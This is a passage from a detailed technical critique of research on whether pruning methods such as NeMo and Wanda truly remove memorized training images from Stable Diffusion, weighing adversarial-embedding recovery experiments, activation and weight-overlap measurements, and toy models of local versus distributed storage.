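They also ran NeMo in rounds. After each pruning, they searched for new adversarial embeddings, ran NeMo on those, and pruned the neurons it found. Each pruning achieved its immediate aim: the MR of the pictures generated after it was 0.18 in the first round, 0.04 in the second, and 0.00 by the fourth. But in all five rounds, the adversarial embeddings reached an MR of at least 0.99. The toy network would behave in the same way if someone deleted w₁, then w₂, then w₃.

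After several rounds, NeMo sometimes detected no memorization even though the embedding still produced the image. NeMo detects memorization only from unusually similar noise estimates in the first step, and some adversarial embeddings presumably produce the image without such estimates. So the experiment shows that five rounds of NeMo are not enough, but not that a better detector would also fail.

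Wanda improved more. The MR after the search fell to 0.46 when Kowalczuk and colleagues selected weights separately for each prompt, compared with 0.71 for random groups of ten prompts, the group size Chavhan and colleagues had used. Selecting weights over all 50 denoising steps instead of the first ten lowered the rate to 0.59. Selecting weights for one image at a time is thus the most effective of these changes, but it is impractical for a model that has memorized many images. A developer would have to remove the weights selected for all of them, which according to Kowalczuk and colleagues is so many that the model's other images get worse.

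The most direct test was to raise the share of weights that Wanda prunes.

| Weights pruned | MR, after search | SSCD, after search | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 14.44 |
| 1% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 16.86 |
| 2% | 0.54 | 0.71 | 18.17 |
| 3% | 0.32 | 0.65 | 20.37 |
| 4% | 0.17 | 0.62 | 23.07 |
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.56 | 25.53 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.40 | 37.34 |

Pruning 10% of the weights almost completely stops recovery of the memorized images, but FID more than doubles. Pruning more weights steadily lowers the recovery rate and raises FID. If a small group of weights stored the images and Wanda ranked that group first, the recovery rate should drop sharply at some low pruning percentage while FID barely changed. The table shows no such percentage.

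All of these rates come from searches of 50 rounds. At 1%, tripling the number of rounds raised the MR from 0.73 to 0.91, so longer searches would probably raise the rates at higher percentages too. At 5%, for instance, the median score is 0.56, and a longer search might move many images past 0.7. But a longer search is also more likely to produce an image that was never stored in the weights, so a higher rate would be harder to interpret.

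### What the extra pruning destroys

Kowalczuk and colleagues also tested the subjects of the memorized images separately. They had Llama 3.1, a language model, write ten paraphrases of each memorized prompt, such as "Radiant Living with Ann Graham Lotz" for "Living in the Light with Ann Graham Lotz". They compared the images generated from the paraphrases before and after pruning 10% of the weights.

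For verbatim prompts, the CLIP score fell from 0.37 to 0.33 after pruning. The FID between images generated before and after pruning was 80.70 for verbatim prompts and 92.46 for template prompts. These FID values are not comparable with those in the table above because they use the original model's output as the reference instead of a set of photographs.

Some of this change is unavoidable, because a paraphrase may itself trigger the memorized image in the original model, and any successful remedy has to change that image. The search also failed on the fine-tuned model in the same paper, which scored 49.2 on the verbatim paraphrases. About 30 points of Wanda's 80.70 therefore look like damage that was not needed to remove the images.

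Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the damage to the pruned weights also encoding ordinary concepts in the memorized images, such as what a woman looks like. This is plausible, but Wanda's selection rule may be partly responsible, since it compares memorized prompts only with an empty prompt. The damage from 10% pruning shows only how much removing the images with Wanda harms the model. A method that distinguished memorized prompts from similar ordinary ones might remove the images with less harm.

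Pruning even the usual 1% does more harm than the FID of 16.86 suggests. Kowalczuk and colleagues used PickScore, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer, to rank pictures from five versions of v1.4: the original, the two pruned models and two fine-tuned ones. The Wanda model had the worst average rank, 3.49, compared with 2.97 for NeMo and 2.61 for the original.

### Who could run the search

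Running DoRI requires the model's weights, to compute the gradients, and the target image, to compute the error. Kowalczuk and colleagues consider misuse by outsiders highly unlikely because such full access is hard to get. It is hard to get for a model behind a web service, but anyone can download Stable Diffusion's weights.

The more important limit is that the search requires the target image, so it cannot reveal an image the attacker has never seen. Someone who already has the image gains little by making a model reproduce it. An adversarial embedding is also not a useful way to pass the image on, since it contains more than three times as many numbers as the compressed image.

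The search can provide evidence that a model still holds an image. Someone who has asked a developer to delete their photograph, for example under the European "right to be forgotten", could use it to check whether the deletion worked. Because the search recovers memorized images much faster than others, Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that it might also help establish whether an image was in the training data.

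On present evidence, pruning gives reasonable protection against people who can only type prompts, but very little against people who have the model's weights and the image. Kowalczuk and colleagues searched for prompts that reproduce the images after pruning with NeMo or Wanda, and found none for either method. They used UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack designed to make a model draw concepts that developers have tried to remove, combined with GCG, which uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap. An extraction test by Chavhan and colleagues also used only prompts and recovered nothing from a pruned model. A working prompt may still exist, because searching over words is harder than adjusting continuous numbers and the searches could have missed it.

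## Does the search recover a stored image or build a new one?

The search for an adversarial embedding uses the target image, so it could gradually encode that image in the embedding, leaving the network only to render it. If so, generating the image from a pruned model would be poor evidence that the weights still store it.

The embedding has 59,136 numbers and the compressed picture has 16,384, so the embedding certainly has room for the picture. The search can set all 77 of the embedding's vectors independently, but an ordinary prompt has much less freedom. Kim and No point out that the filler positions after a prompt hold nearly identical vectors, so a prompt of ten one-token words supplies only about 12 distinct vectors, or 9,216 numbers.

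A larger input does not guarantee that the network can produce every picture, since many inputs might lead to the same output. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether the search could reproduce 100 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday scenes. They ran the search on each photograph for 1,000 rounds and generated five pictures per embedding with Stable Diffusion v1.4. The pictures all scored above 0.7, and the examples in the paper are almost perfect copies. Given enough rounds, the search can make the model produce images it has not memorized.

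### Memorized images appear much sooner

Kowalczuk and colleagues reply that the search reproduces memorized images much faster than other images. Verbatim memorized images need about 10 rounds to pass the threshold, while COCO photographs need about 500. Pictures that v1.4 itself had generated from COCO captions took about 200. They included these pictures as a hard case, because the model can already draw such a picture from some prompt and starting noise without having memorized it.

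Every search starts from the image's own caption. The table compares the verbatim images in the pruned models with ordinary training images from LAION. Because of the differences between them, the main experiments limited the search to 50 rounds.

| Rounds | MR, NeMo | MR, Wanda | MR, ordinary images | SSCD, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
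| 50 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

For ordinary images at 50 rounds, the paper's main table lists an MR of 0.00, but its text and appendix give 0.02. The difference is small, but the 0.02 figure contradicts the paper's statement that the search never falsely reports memorization. The figure of 500 rounds is roughly how long a typical COCO photograph takes to pass the threshold, but a quarter of the ordinary LAION images pass it by round 150.

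The evidence that the search recovers stored images is strongest for NeMo. One round of search leaves the typical score for ordinary images at 0.17, the same as with no search, but it brings back 73% of the verbatim images after NeMo is applied. One round could hardly have built those images, so the network must be supplying nearly all of their content.

The results for Wanda are less clear because most recoveries take tens of rounds, and that many rounds also bring ordinary images closer to their targets. But the gap between 0.73 and 0.02 is large, so I expect that the search built few of the images recovered within 50 rounds. I am less confident about the recoveries that appear only at 100 or 150 rounds.

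For template memorization, the speed difference mostly disappears. After 50 rounds, the typical template image scores 0.55 with NeMo and 0.51 with Wanda, compared with 0.48 for ordinary images. After 150 rounds, the template scores are 0.65 with NeMo and 0.54 with Wanda, and ordinary images score 0.65. But when Kowalczuk and colleagues searched for the pictures the model generates from template prompts, instead of the training images, a few rounds were enough. So the slow part of the search is probably building the details that distinguish the training image from those pictures.

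### Limiting the length of the embedding

The embedding's length (its Euclidean norm) stays low during the search when the target is a memorized image and rises sharply when the target is not memorized. This is probably because longer text vectors produce larger values in the cross-attention layers and can make the attention more selective, so they can push the image further from what the network would otherwise generate.

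Kowalczuk and colleagues tried to use this difference to block false recoveries. They encoded 400,000 COCO captions and found lengths clustered around 250, with a standard deviation of about 2. By optimizing the tokens, they also found inputs with lengths as low as 220 and as high as 280. They then repeated the search with a cap c on the length. Whenever an update took the embedding past the cap, they scaled it back:

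y ← y · c / ‖y‖

The search took 2,000 rounds to reproduce images that the model had not memorized when the cap was 280, and 10,000 rounds when the cap was 220.

A cap on length cannot do much more than this, because it restricts only one property of the embedding. Even fixing the length exactly would leave 59,135 of the embedding's 59,136 degrees of freedom. Random Gaussian numbers also give an embedding with a length of about √59,136, or 243, so a normal length doesn't show that an embedding resembles a real prompt. A stricter test could force the filler vectors to be identical, as they nearly are in real prompts. For a short prompt, that would leave fewer free numbers than the compressed picture has.

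Capping the embedding looks like a better way to tell recovery from construction than the search Kowalczuk and colleagues used for their main results. With the cap at 220, the search still reproduced memorized images within 50 rounds, even after pruning, while other images took about 200 times as long. Without a cap, other images took only about ten times the 50-round limit. Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that constraining the embedding may be futile, which understates this result. However, they give only approximate round counts for the capped search, so its error rate is unknown.

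### How easily the search reaches an image

The 50-round limit is an empirical cut-off, and nothing in the method makes it the point where the search stops recovering a stored image and starts building a new one. Kowalczuk and colleagues chose it after seeing how long different groups of images took on v1.4, with one optimizer and one learning rate. They used the same limit on v2.0 without reporting a control on ordinary images for that model.

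The test measures how easily the search reaches an image, and memorization is only one factor that can affect this. Pictures generated by the model took 200 rounds instead of 500, presumably because they resemble its usual output. The memorized images include many product photographs and podcast covers, which may be easier to generate than a crowded street. This difference is unlikely to explain recovery after one round, but it could matter for images that need 40.

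Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*, treat memorization as a matter of degree from the start. Their method searches for a distribution of starting noise that makes the model generate a chosen image every time. For text-to-image models, it searches for a distribution of prompts as well. In a test on two collections of face photographs, it succeeded for every image, so success alone could not identify the memorized ones. They therefore measure how far the noise has to depart from the standard Gaussian noise that the model normally receives:

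½ · Σ (μ_i² + σ_i² − log σ_i² − 1)

Here μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of the i-th noise number. The score is 0 if normal noise already produces the image, and it grows as the noise has to become more specialized, so a low score means strong memorization. On v1.4, the measure identified 84% of 76 known memorized images without using the captions, at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms.

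In another experiment, Ma and colleagues found that some face photographs held out of training scored as more memorized than some that the model had trained on. So an image can be easy to reach even if it wasn't in the training data. Training images can also be hard to reach. The ordinary LAION images in the table above were in the training data, but the search reproduced only 2% of them within 50 rounds. This counts against using the search to tell whether an image was in the training data, except when the model has memorized it.

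The main comparison is also mismatched, because the memorized images come from pruned models while the ordinary images appear to come from the unpruned one. The paper lists the unpruned model's FID of 14.44 in the rows for ordinary images. Pruning 1% of the weights probably makes ordinary images harder to build. If so, testing ordinary images on the pruned models too would strengthen the paper's case.

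The mismatch matters more for heavy pruning. After Wanda removes 10% of the weights, the search does worse on verbatim images (an MR of 0.01 and a typical score of 0.40) than on ordinary images in the unpruned model (0.02 and 0.48). Either the pruning has removed the memorized images, or it has damaged the model so badly that the search can build little in 50 rounds. Running the search for ordinary images on the same pruned model would help distinguish these explanations.

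### The same objection in concept erasure

Researchers faced this problem earlier in work on concept erasure, which tries to stop a model from drawing a whole category, such as an artist's style or a kind of object. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) attacked seven erasure methods with textual inversion. This technique learns the vector for a new "word" from a few example images while the model's weights stay fixed. The attacker can then use that word in a prompt, such as "A photo of a [new word]".

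A single word vector in v1.4 has 768 numbers, so it can encode much less of a picture than DoRI's embedding can. The target is also much less specific, because any church counts. After 1,000 optimization steps, the share of pictures that a classifier recognized as the erased object rose from 9.89% to 57.94%, averaged over ten objects and all seven methods. The unmodified model scored 77.9%.

Pham and colleagues recognized that these results would mean little if textual inversion could teach a model entirely new concepts. They first compared four film characters. In LAION, they found many images of Sonic and Miles Morales, few of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spider-Man 2099. Textual inversion worked much worse for the two rare characters, though characters also differ in how hard they are to draw.

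Their second control avoids that problem. They trained two small models from scratch on handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and one on every digit except zero. Textual inversion produced worse zeros with the second model. This is the right kind of comparison, but it tests a category instead of a particular image, and the paper shows only sample pictures, with no success rates.

Textual inversion can also fail on larger models. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) found that it recovered little from models treated with three of the erasure methods they tested, including STEREO. But failure can be misleading too, since in the few cases where Pham and colleagues could not recover a concept, the erased models could also produce poor images for unrelated prompts.

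In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) searched for starting noise instead of a text input. In models from which a concept had been erased, they found noise that generated high-quality images of that concept. This noise was about as likely as the noise for images of other subjects. They infer that the concept persists in the model. But suitable noise may exist for almost any image, including images of things the model never learned. Their comparison with other subjects cannot rule this out if the model had learned those subjects too.

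### A model trained without the image

The cleanest control for DoRI would use two models trained identically, except that one model's training data lacks the memorized image. Running the search for that image on both models would show how much training on it speeds up the search, and the image's simplicity or subject could not explain the difference. Kowalczuk and colleagues report no such experiment, and there seems to be no published one for a memorized image in Stable Diffusion.

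Ma and colleagues came fairly close with a much smaller model. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, once with its near-duplicates and once after reducing each of 666 groups of duplicates to a single image. They found less memorization of those 666 images in the model trained on the deduplicated data. This supports the idea that repetition during training makes an image easier for a search to find. But the second model had still trained on one copy of each image, and the search was over noise, not text embeddings.

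Properly removing an image from the training data is hard because a model can still learn the picture from near-duplicates. Ma and colleagues also tried an existing leave-one-out measure, which compares how likely an image is under models trained with and without it. The measure did no better than chance at identifying the CIFAR-10 images that their model reproduced, possibly in part because near-duplicates remained in the training data. For Stable Diffusion, the control would have to exclude every near-copy of an image, and the most strongly memorized images have many.

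Training Stable Diffusion again from scratch would be expensive, but a cheaper test is possible. Chavhan and colleagues already made v1.5 memorize a few new photographs by training it further on data that included 50 copies of each. Researchers could run DoRI for those photographs on the model before and after this extra training. If the search took hundreds of rounds before and about ten after, the extra training would have to be the cause. This would test whether fast recovery is a reliable sign that a model has memorized an image. It would not settle the matter for Webster's images, because the model may store images learned during the original training differently.

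## Do different triggers for one image use the same parts of the network?

The recoveries from pruned models show that a memorized image has more than one trigger, but not whether those triggers use the same neurons and weights. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this by making 100 triggers for a single memorized image. They measured how far apart the embeddings are, how much the activations differ, and which weights NeMo and Wanda select for each trigger. In their ICML 2026 slides, they mark the locality assumption as "refuted" on all three counts.

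### Triggers from a hundred random starts

For each trigger, Kowalczuk and colleagues started from an embedding of random Gaussian numbers and ran DoRI for 50 rounds. All 100 searches reached the image, with SSCD scores clearly above 0.7. They repeated the experiment starting from the embeddings of 100 ordinary LAION prompts, and all of those searches also reached the image.

In both experiments, the triggers ended up further apart than their starting points, which surprised Kowalczuk and colleagues. They also write that almost every trigger stayed close to where it started, but this is true only in a relative sense. According to the plots in the final version of their paper, the search moved the embeddings by roughly 150 to 200. A random start has a length of about 243, and two random starts are typically √(2 × 59,136), or about 344, apart.

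At least for this image, the result rules out the claim that all triggers lie in one region around the caption. But these triggers are not encodings of prompts, and Kowalczuk and colleagues say the triggers bear no relation to natural prompts, so triggers that people can type might still be clustered.

The scatter is also less surprising given the size of the embedding, which the paper does not discuss. The embedding has 59,136 numbers, and requiring one exact compressed picture from one starting noise puts 16,384 conditions on them. That normally leaves 42,752 independent directions in which the embedding can change without changing the picture.

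Suppose, as a simple case, that the triggers formed a flat surface with 42,752 dimensions, passing through the origin. A random start would be about √16,384, or 128, from the nearest trigger. The triggers nearest to two random starts would typically be √(2 × 42,752), or about 292, apart. A search from any start could therefore find a trigger a moderate distance away, and the triggers found this way would be almost as scattered as the starts, whichever weights store the image.

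The real set of triggers is surely curved, and a trigger also has to work from every starting noise. Four starting noises would impose 65,536 conditions, more than there are unknowns. But for a memorized image, these conditions are largely redundant because the model produces nearly the same picture from any noise. The copy also doesn't have to be exact, since it only has to score above 0.7. The spare dimensions are a good reason to expect scatter, but they don't prove that it had to occur.

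They also don't explain why the triggers were further apart than the starts, since in the flat case they would be slightly closer together. The optimizer may be responsible. Adam adjusts the step size for each number separately, so numbers that hardly affect the picture can move about as much as numbers that matter. If every number took 50 steps of 0.1 in random directions, the embedding would move by about 0.1 × √50 × 243, or 172, which is within the range that Kowalczuk and colleagues measured. Moving random points by even 150 each in unrelated directions would raise the typical distance between them from 344 to about 404. Running the search for 50 rounds towards an image the model has not memorized would show whether the extra spread is related to memorization.

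### Activations that differ as much as for different images

Because NeMo and Wanda choose what to prune from activations, Kowalczuk and colleagues also measured how much these vary between triggers. They defined the discrepancy between two embeddings y_i and y_j in a given layer as

d(y_i, y_j) = ‖a(y_i) − a(y_j)‖²

where a(y) is the list of the layer's activations for embedding y. They averaged this over all pairs in a set of N embeddings:

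mean discrepancy = 1/(N − 1)² · Σ_{i≠j} d(y_i, y_j)

The paper's text calls this a distance, but the formula squares it. The divisor is also slightly too small, which makes the average about 1% too high when N is 100. Neither detail affects the comparison, because both sets have 100 embeddings.

Kowalczuk and colleagues compared the activations produced by two sets of inputs. One set contained the 100 triggers that had started from random numbers, all for the same image, and the other contained the prompts of 100 different memorized images. They kept the starting noise fixed and recorded activations in the first denoising step, in the seven blocks where NeMo searches. They expected that, if memorization were local, activations would vary much less across the triggers for one image than across the prompts for different images.

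In NeMo's value layers, the two sets had about the same discrepancy. In the feed-forward layers that Wanda prunes, the discrepancy was slightly lower for the triggers of one image, but still large. Kowalczuk and colleagues take this as evidence that each trigger causes its own pattern of activity.

For the value layers, this adds almost nothing to the finding that the embeddings are scattered. In the notation of Hintersdorf and colleagues, a value layer computes V = yW_V, where the matrix W_V is fixed. The difference between two triggers' activations is therefore

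V_i − V_j = (y_i − y_j) W_V

If the embeddings are far apart, their activations will be too, unless the difference happens to lie in directions that W_V ignores. The same would be true of a value layer filled with random weights, which could not have memorized anything. (If the discrepancy uses NeMo's averages of absolute activations, the relation is no longer linear, but the activations still depend only on the embedding.)

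The activations for two triggers can also share a small signal even when the total distance between them is large. In the toy network from the first section, two triggers can have no active number in common, although everything after the sum is identical. A more informative test would be to look for a direction in activation space along which all triggers for one image have similar values that differ from those of prompts for other images.

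### A fairer comparison

The prompts for different images are also a questionable baseline, because they differ from the triggers both in leading to different images and in coming from real text. Real prompts have similar lengths and repeated filler vectors, so they occupy a small, orderly part of embedding space, while triggers found from random starts have no such structure. If the random starts increase the discrepancy, they could cancel out a reduction that comes from sharing an image.

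Two other comparisons would avoid this problem, though the paper reports neither:

- Run the search from random starts for 100 different memorized images, and compare those embeddings with the 100 triggers for one image. Then only the target differs.
- Use only real text. Hong and colleagues' list for Stable Diffusion 1 has about 20 prompts per image, so researchers could compare prompts for the same image with prompts for different ones, with no adversarial embeddings at all.

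The second comparison would probably be more relevant to NeMo and Wanda, since both were designed for prompts.

### Signs of convergence further on

In an appendix, Kowalczuk and colleagues extended the measurement to the whole U-Net, covering the convolutional layers and the query, key, value and feed-forward layers of the self-attention and cross-attention modules. (Self-attention lets different positions in the picture exchange information without using the text directly.) In all of these layers, they found high discrepancy among the triggers for one image, and they concluded that locality is "not present in any layer".

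However, the same appendix reports that in layers that work directly on image features, such as the query layers in self-attention, the discrepancy was significantly higher for different images than for triggers of one image. The gap grew in deeper layers. According to the paper's slides, this pattern should appear if locality holds.

Kowalczuk and colleagues say this is to be expected because a model must have different activations when it draws different images. That is reasonable, but it also means that the activations from triggers for the same image should become more alike as the signal moves through the network. The triggers may enter by different routes and then converge on a shared process that draws the image. Kowalczuk and colleagues come close to saying this elsewhere. Citing others' work on "spiky" activations, they suggest that an embedding does not have to be exact as long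 as it steers the model towards the memorized internal state. They also describe pruning as removing only one pathway to that state.

Convergence would not show that a few weights store the image, though. A model generating the same picture from different triggers should have similar image features whether ten weights or ten million produced them. Both local and distributed storage should therefore lead to high discrepancy near the text input and lower discrepancy near the picture, so the measurement cannot easily distinguish them.

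Recording only the first denoising step also limits the result for the feed-forward layers, because Wanda combines the weights it selects over several steps. The value layers are unaffected, since their output is the same at every step. Later steps would probably show a larger gap between triggers for one image and triggers for many images, but partly for the trivial reason that the network would by then be processing nearly the same half-finished picture for each trigger of the same image. To isolate the effect of the embedding, researchers could give the network the same noisy picture with each trigger and repeat this at several noise levels.

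### How far the selected weights overlap

The third measurement is closer to the question because it looks at the weights themselves. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran NeMo and Wanda separately on each of the 100 triggers and compared the selections. If W_i and W_j are the sets of weights selected in a layer for two triggers, their agreement is

agreement = |W_i ∩ W_j| / |W_i ∪ W_j|

This is the overlap measure from the 2024 Wanda experiments. It equals 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have no elements in common. Kowalczuk and colleagues averaged it over all pairs of triggers.

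For Wanda, agreement was below 0.6 in most of the seven layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others. Agreement was similar among prompts for different images. Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that neither method can consistently locate the weights responsible for an image.

Chavhan and colleagues had used the same measure two years earlier to argue the opposite, that memorized images share a small part of the network. Their figures are not directly comparable with the later ones because they pooled at least ten prompts per selection, which smooths out differences between individual prompts. They also covered all 16 feed-forward blocks and found high overlap in those that scale the picture back up. The later comparison leaves out those blocks.

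Two sets of equal size with an agreement of 0.6 share three-quarters of their weights. That is substantial overlap, far above the 0.005 expected by chance. But prompts for different images overlap about as much, so the shared weights do not seem to be specific to one image.

Averaging over pairs also leaves out what matters most, which is how many weights all the triggers share. Two invented cases with the same pairwise agreement of 0.6 show this:

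- Every trigger selects the same core of weights, which makes up three-quarters of its set, and the rest of each set is unique to that trigger. All 100 triggers share the core.
- Every trigger selects each weight in a common pool with a probability of 0.75, independently of the other triggers. The chance that all 100 select a particular weight is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion, so they almost certainly share none.

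Kowalczuk and colleagues could tell these cases apart by counting the weights that appear in all 100 selections, but they report only the average over pairs.

NeMo's high agreement is partly an artefact of the scoring. When NeMo selects no neurons in a layer for either trigger in a pair, Kowalczuk and colleagues set the agreement to 1, and they acknowledge that this explains the high values in some layers. If NeMo selected no neurons in a layer for 90 of the 100 triggers, about 81% of the pairs would count as perfect agreement, and the average would exceed 0.8 even if no two triggers shared a neuron.

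The first layer avoids most of this problem because NeMo finds most of its neurons there. But the sets there are so small that the measure is coarse. For example, two sets of four neurons that differ in one neuron have an agreement of only 0.6. NeMo's refinement stage may also add differences. When disabling either of two neurons would stop the copying, a small difference between triggers can determine which one NeMo keeps. NeMo could therefore list different neurons for two triggers that use the same ones.

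Kowalczuk and colleagues also point out that when they pruned the model repeatedly, NeMo selected different weights for each new set of adversarial embeddings. It had to, because the earlier weights were already zero. They also searched for each new embedding on a model that already lacked those weights, so they could only find triggers that did not need them.

Researchers could test this more directly, without any further search, by pruning the neurons selected for one of the 100 triggers and counting how many of the other 99 still reproduce the image. If most of them stopped working, the triggers would depend on the same neurons even though their embeddings are far apart. Agreement can't show this dependence because it only compares two lists of selected neurons.

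### Different layers for NeMo and Wanda

Kowalczuk and colleagues also compared where in the U-Net NeMo and Wanda select weights, this time for all the verbatim memorized images. NeMo selected neurons only in the first, third, fourth and fifth of the seven value layers, and mostly in the first. Wanda selected weights in all seven of the feed-forward layers they examined. Kowalczuk and colleagues count this inconsistency as further evidence against locality.

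The two methods could not select the same weights, however, because they search different kinds of layers. Only the depth of the selected weights can be compared, and much of the difference in depth comes from the methods' selection rules. Wanda starts from the top 1% of weights in every layer, so it will nearly always select some in each layer, even for an ordinary prompt. This rule largely accounts for Kowalczuk and colleagues' statement that Wanda finds traces of memorized content in the deeper layers.

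If NeMo selects no neurons in a layer, that is equally weak evidence that the layer plays no part. When Hintersdorf and colleagues disabled whole value layers, the seventh was one of the two with the largest effect on copying, yet NeMo selects no neurons there for the verbatim images. Its refinement stage probably drops the candidates in the seventh layer because disabling those in the first is enough to stop the copying, whether or not the model uses both.

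## Does the failure of pruning show that storage is distributed?

The failure of pruning does not by itself show that storage is distributed. Kowalczuk and colleagues write that it suggests the "underlying assumption of localized memorization is flawed". But pruning with NeMo or Wanda assumes both that a few weights store the image and that the method selects those weights. If the image comes back after pruning, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the recovery does not show which.

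Even if the search for adversarial embeddings really retrieves stored images, there are at least four possible explanations:

- Spread storage: very many weights each hold a little of the image, so deleting a few hardly affects it.
- Many routes: a small group of weights stores the image, but different inputs can reach that group through different neurons. Pruning cut only the caption's route.
- Several copies: the network holds the image more than once, and pruning disabled only the copy that the caption leads to.
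- Unsearched layers: a small group of weights stores the image in a part of the network that neither method searches.

Storage in an unsearched layer cannot be the whole explanation. Pruning stopped the caption from producing the image, so the pruned weights must have mattered for the caption. If the image is stored in an unsearched layer, the pruned weights must have carried the caption's signal to it.

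### A network with two inputs

A smaller version of the toy network from the first section shows why the recovery experiment cannot separate these explanations. It has two input neurons with weights w₁ = w₂ = 1, and it stores one "image", the vector v = (4, 1, 3). Its output is

x = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂) · v

The caption is the input (1, 0), which gives (4, 1, 3). Setting w₁ to zero changes the caption's output to (0, 0, 0), so the image seems to be gone. But the input (0, 1) still gives (4, 1, 3).

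Gradient descent finds such an input easily. With w₁ at zero, the squared error between output and image is 26(e₂ − 1)², because the squared length of v is 26. At the caption, where e₂ = 0, the slope is −52. One step with a learning rate of 1/52 raises e₂ to 1, and the new input (1, 1) returns the image exactly. A single round of search recovered most verbatim images from NeMo's pruned models, and it may have worked in a similar way.

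The image can instead be spread over 100 storage units. Each unit receives the same sum, w₁e₁ + w₂e₂, and adds (0.04, 0.01, 0.03) to the output. The two networks give the same output for every input and every setting of w₁ and w₂. The caption therefore still gives (4, 1, 3), deleting w₁ gives (0, 0, 0), the input (0, 1) brings the image back, and the search takes the same step. No experiment that only prunes the input neurons and varies the input can distinguish the two networks.

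A third version has two full copies of v, with one input neuron leading to each. It also passes and fails the same tests. The three networks differ only when someone deletes part of the storage itself:

| Network | w₁ deleted, input (1, 0) | w₁ deleted, input (0, 1) | One storage unit deleted, input (1, 0) | One storage unit deleted, input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one stored vector | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 3) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
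| 100 small units | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 3) | (3.96, 0.99, 2.97) | (3.96, 0.99, 2.97) |
| two copies, first one deleted | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 3) | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 3) |

NeMo prunes the value layers, where the text enters the U-Net, so its results correspond mainly to the two columns in which w₁ is deleted.

### What each explanation predicts

The same reasoning gives predictions for Stable Diffusion. "Downstream" here means closer to the finished picture, after the text has already acted on it.

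| Explanation | Repeated pruning | Triggers found from random starts | Ablation further downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| spread storage | the image fades slowly, and other images get worse too | all work, and no small group of weights is necessary for them | copying weakens gradually |
| many routes | sharp copies return until the routes run out | all work, and all need the same small group of weights | deleting one small group stops every trigger |
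| several copies | sharp copies return until the last copy is gone | all work, but different triggers need different groups | deleting one small group stops only some triggers |
| unsearched layers | sharp copies keep returning | all work, and all need the same small group of weights | deleting a small group stops every trigger, but only in the right layer |

All four explanations predict that searches from random starts will succeed, so that success does not favor any one of them. To distinguish them, we need to know which weights the triggers depend on, and the existing measurements of activations and selected weights do not show this.

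When Kowalczuk and colleagues applied NeMo five times, the recovered images did not fade, and their typical SSCD score was 0.92 in every round. This is little evidence against distributed storage, because NeMo removes so few weights that an image spread over millions of them would not visibly fade either. If each round disabled about four neurons, five rounds would remove some 15,000 weights, or 0.002% of the U-Net.

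The result is harder to explain by several copies, because nearly every image would need at least six. The network has room for that many, since six copies of 112 compressed pictures come to about 11 million numbers, or 1.4% of the number of weights in the U-Net. Some pictures also appear many times in the training data, perhaps with different captions, so the model could have learned the repeats separately. But there is no direct evidence that it did, and a single copy that can be reached by many routes would explain the result more simply.

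In an appendix to the NeMo paper, Hintersdorf and colleagues disabled neurons in the value layers and compared the attention layers' outputs for 500 ordinary prompts. The outputs hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 even with 50 neurons disabled. They concluded that other neurons can replace the disabled ones for ordinary prompts but not for memorized ones, since the copying stops. The later recoveries suggest that other neurons can replace them for memorized images too, once the embedding is changed to use those neurons.

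The same appendix shows that some very strongly memorized prompts depend on many neurons in several layers. So even a single caption can trigger a memorized image through more than one pathway in the network.

Lian and colleagues suppressed attention heads in progressively more cross-attention layers, starting with the earliest. Suppressing heads in only the first two layers lowered the average SSCD score from 0.51 to 0.37 in v1.4 and from 0.63 to 0.60 in v2.0, so most of the drop for the first four layers came from adding the third and fourth. Because text enters the U-Net through all of these layers, including the deeper ones, the experiment does not isolate weights downstream of the text input, and it does not show which weights supply the picture.

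Wanda is closer to a downstream ablation because it prunes layers that process text and image information together. As it prunes up to 10% of the weights, recovery of memorized images falls gradually and other images get worse. This is the best evidence that storage is distributed.

The gradual fall is an average over 112 images, but most individual images also seem to fade gradually. If each image depended on its own small group of weights and vanished suddenly when Wanda pruned that group, the average would still fall smoothly as long as Wanda reached the groups at different percentages. Most scores would then be either high or low. Instead, with 4% of the weights pruned, the median score after the search is 0.62, with a typical deviation of only 0.08.

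NeMo's neurons look more like on-off switches. Halving their activations also gave a median score of 0.62, but the typical deviation was 0.29, which suggests that some copies remained nearly intact while others disappeared. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, because the Wanda scores come after a search that stopped at 50 rounds, so some of the faded images may be unfinished recoveries. Still, the best explanation of NeMo's failure seems to be that the model has many routes to the same image, while distributed storage remains a serious possibility for Wanda's.

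### What the paper claims

Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the weights of only a few kinds of layer and worked mainly with one model, Stable Diffusion v1.4. They say that self-attention or convolutional layers might show signs of locality, and that they know of no method that looks for memorization weights in those layers.

They defend their choice of layers by citing the NeMo test on convolutional layers, but that test is weak evidence because it disabled neurons at random. The image could therefore still be stored in a layer they didn't search.

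Kowalczuk and colleagues titled their July 2025 paper *Finding Dori: Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Is Less Local Than Assumed*. In October 2025, they changed "Is Less Local Than Assumed" to "Is Not Local". The ICML 2026 version is titled *Finding DoRI: Discovery of Retained Images in Diffusion Models*, which doesn't mention locality.

The text has changed less than the title. All three abstracts describe memorization as "not inherently local". This could mean that memorization is never local, but the experiments support only the weaker reading, that it need not be local. The October and 2026 versions both say that memorization "appears to be distributed throughout the model", and the 2026 version still has a section headed "Images are Not Memorized in a Subset of Weights".

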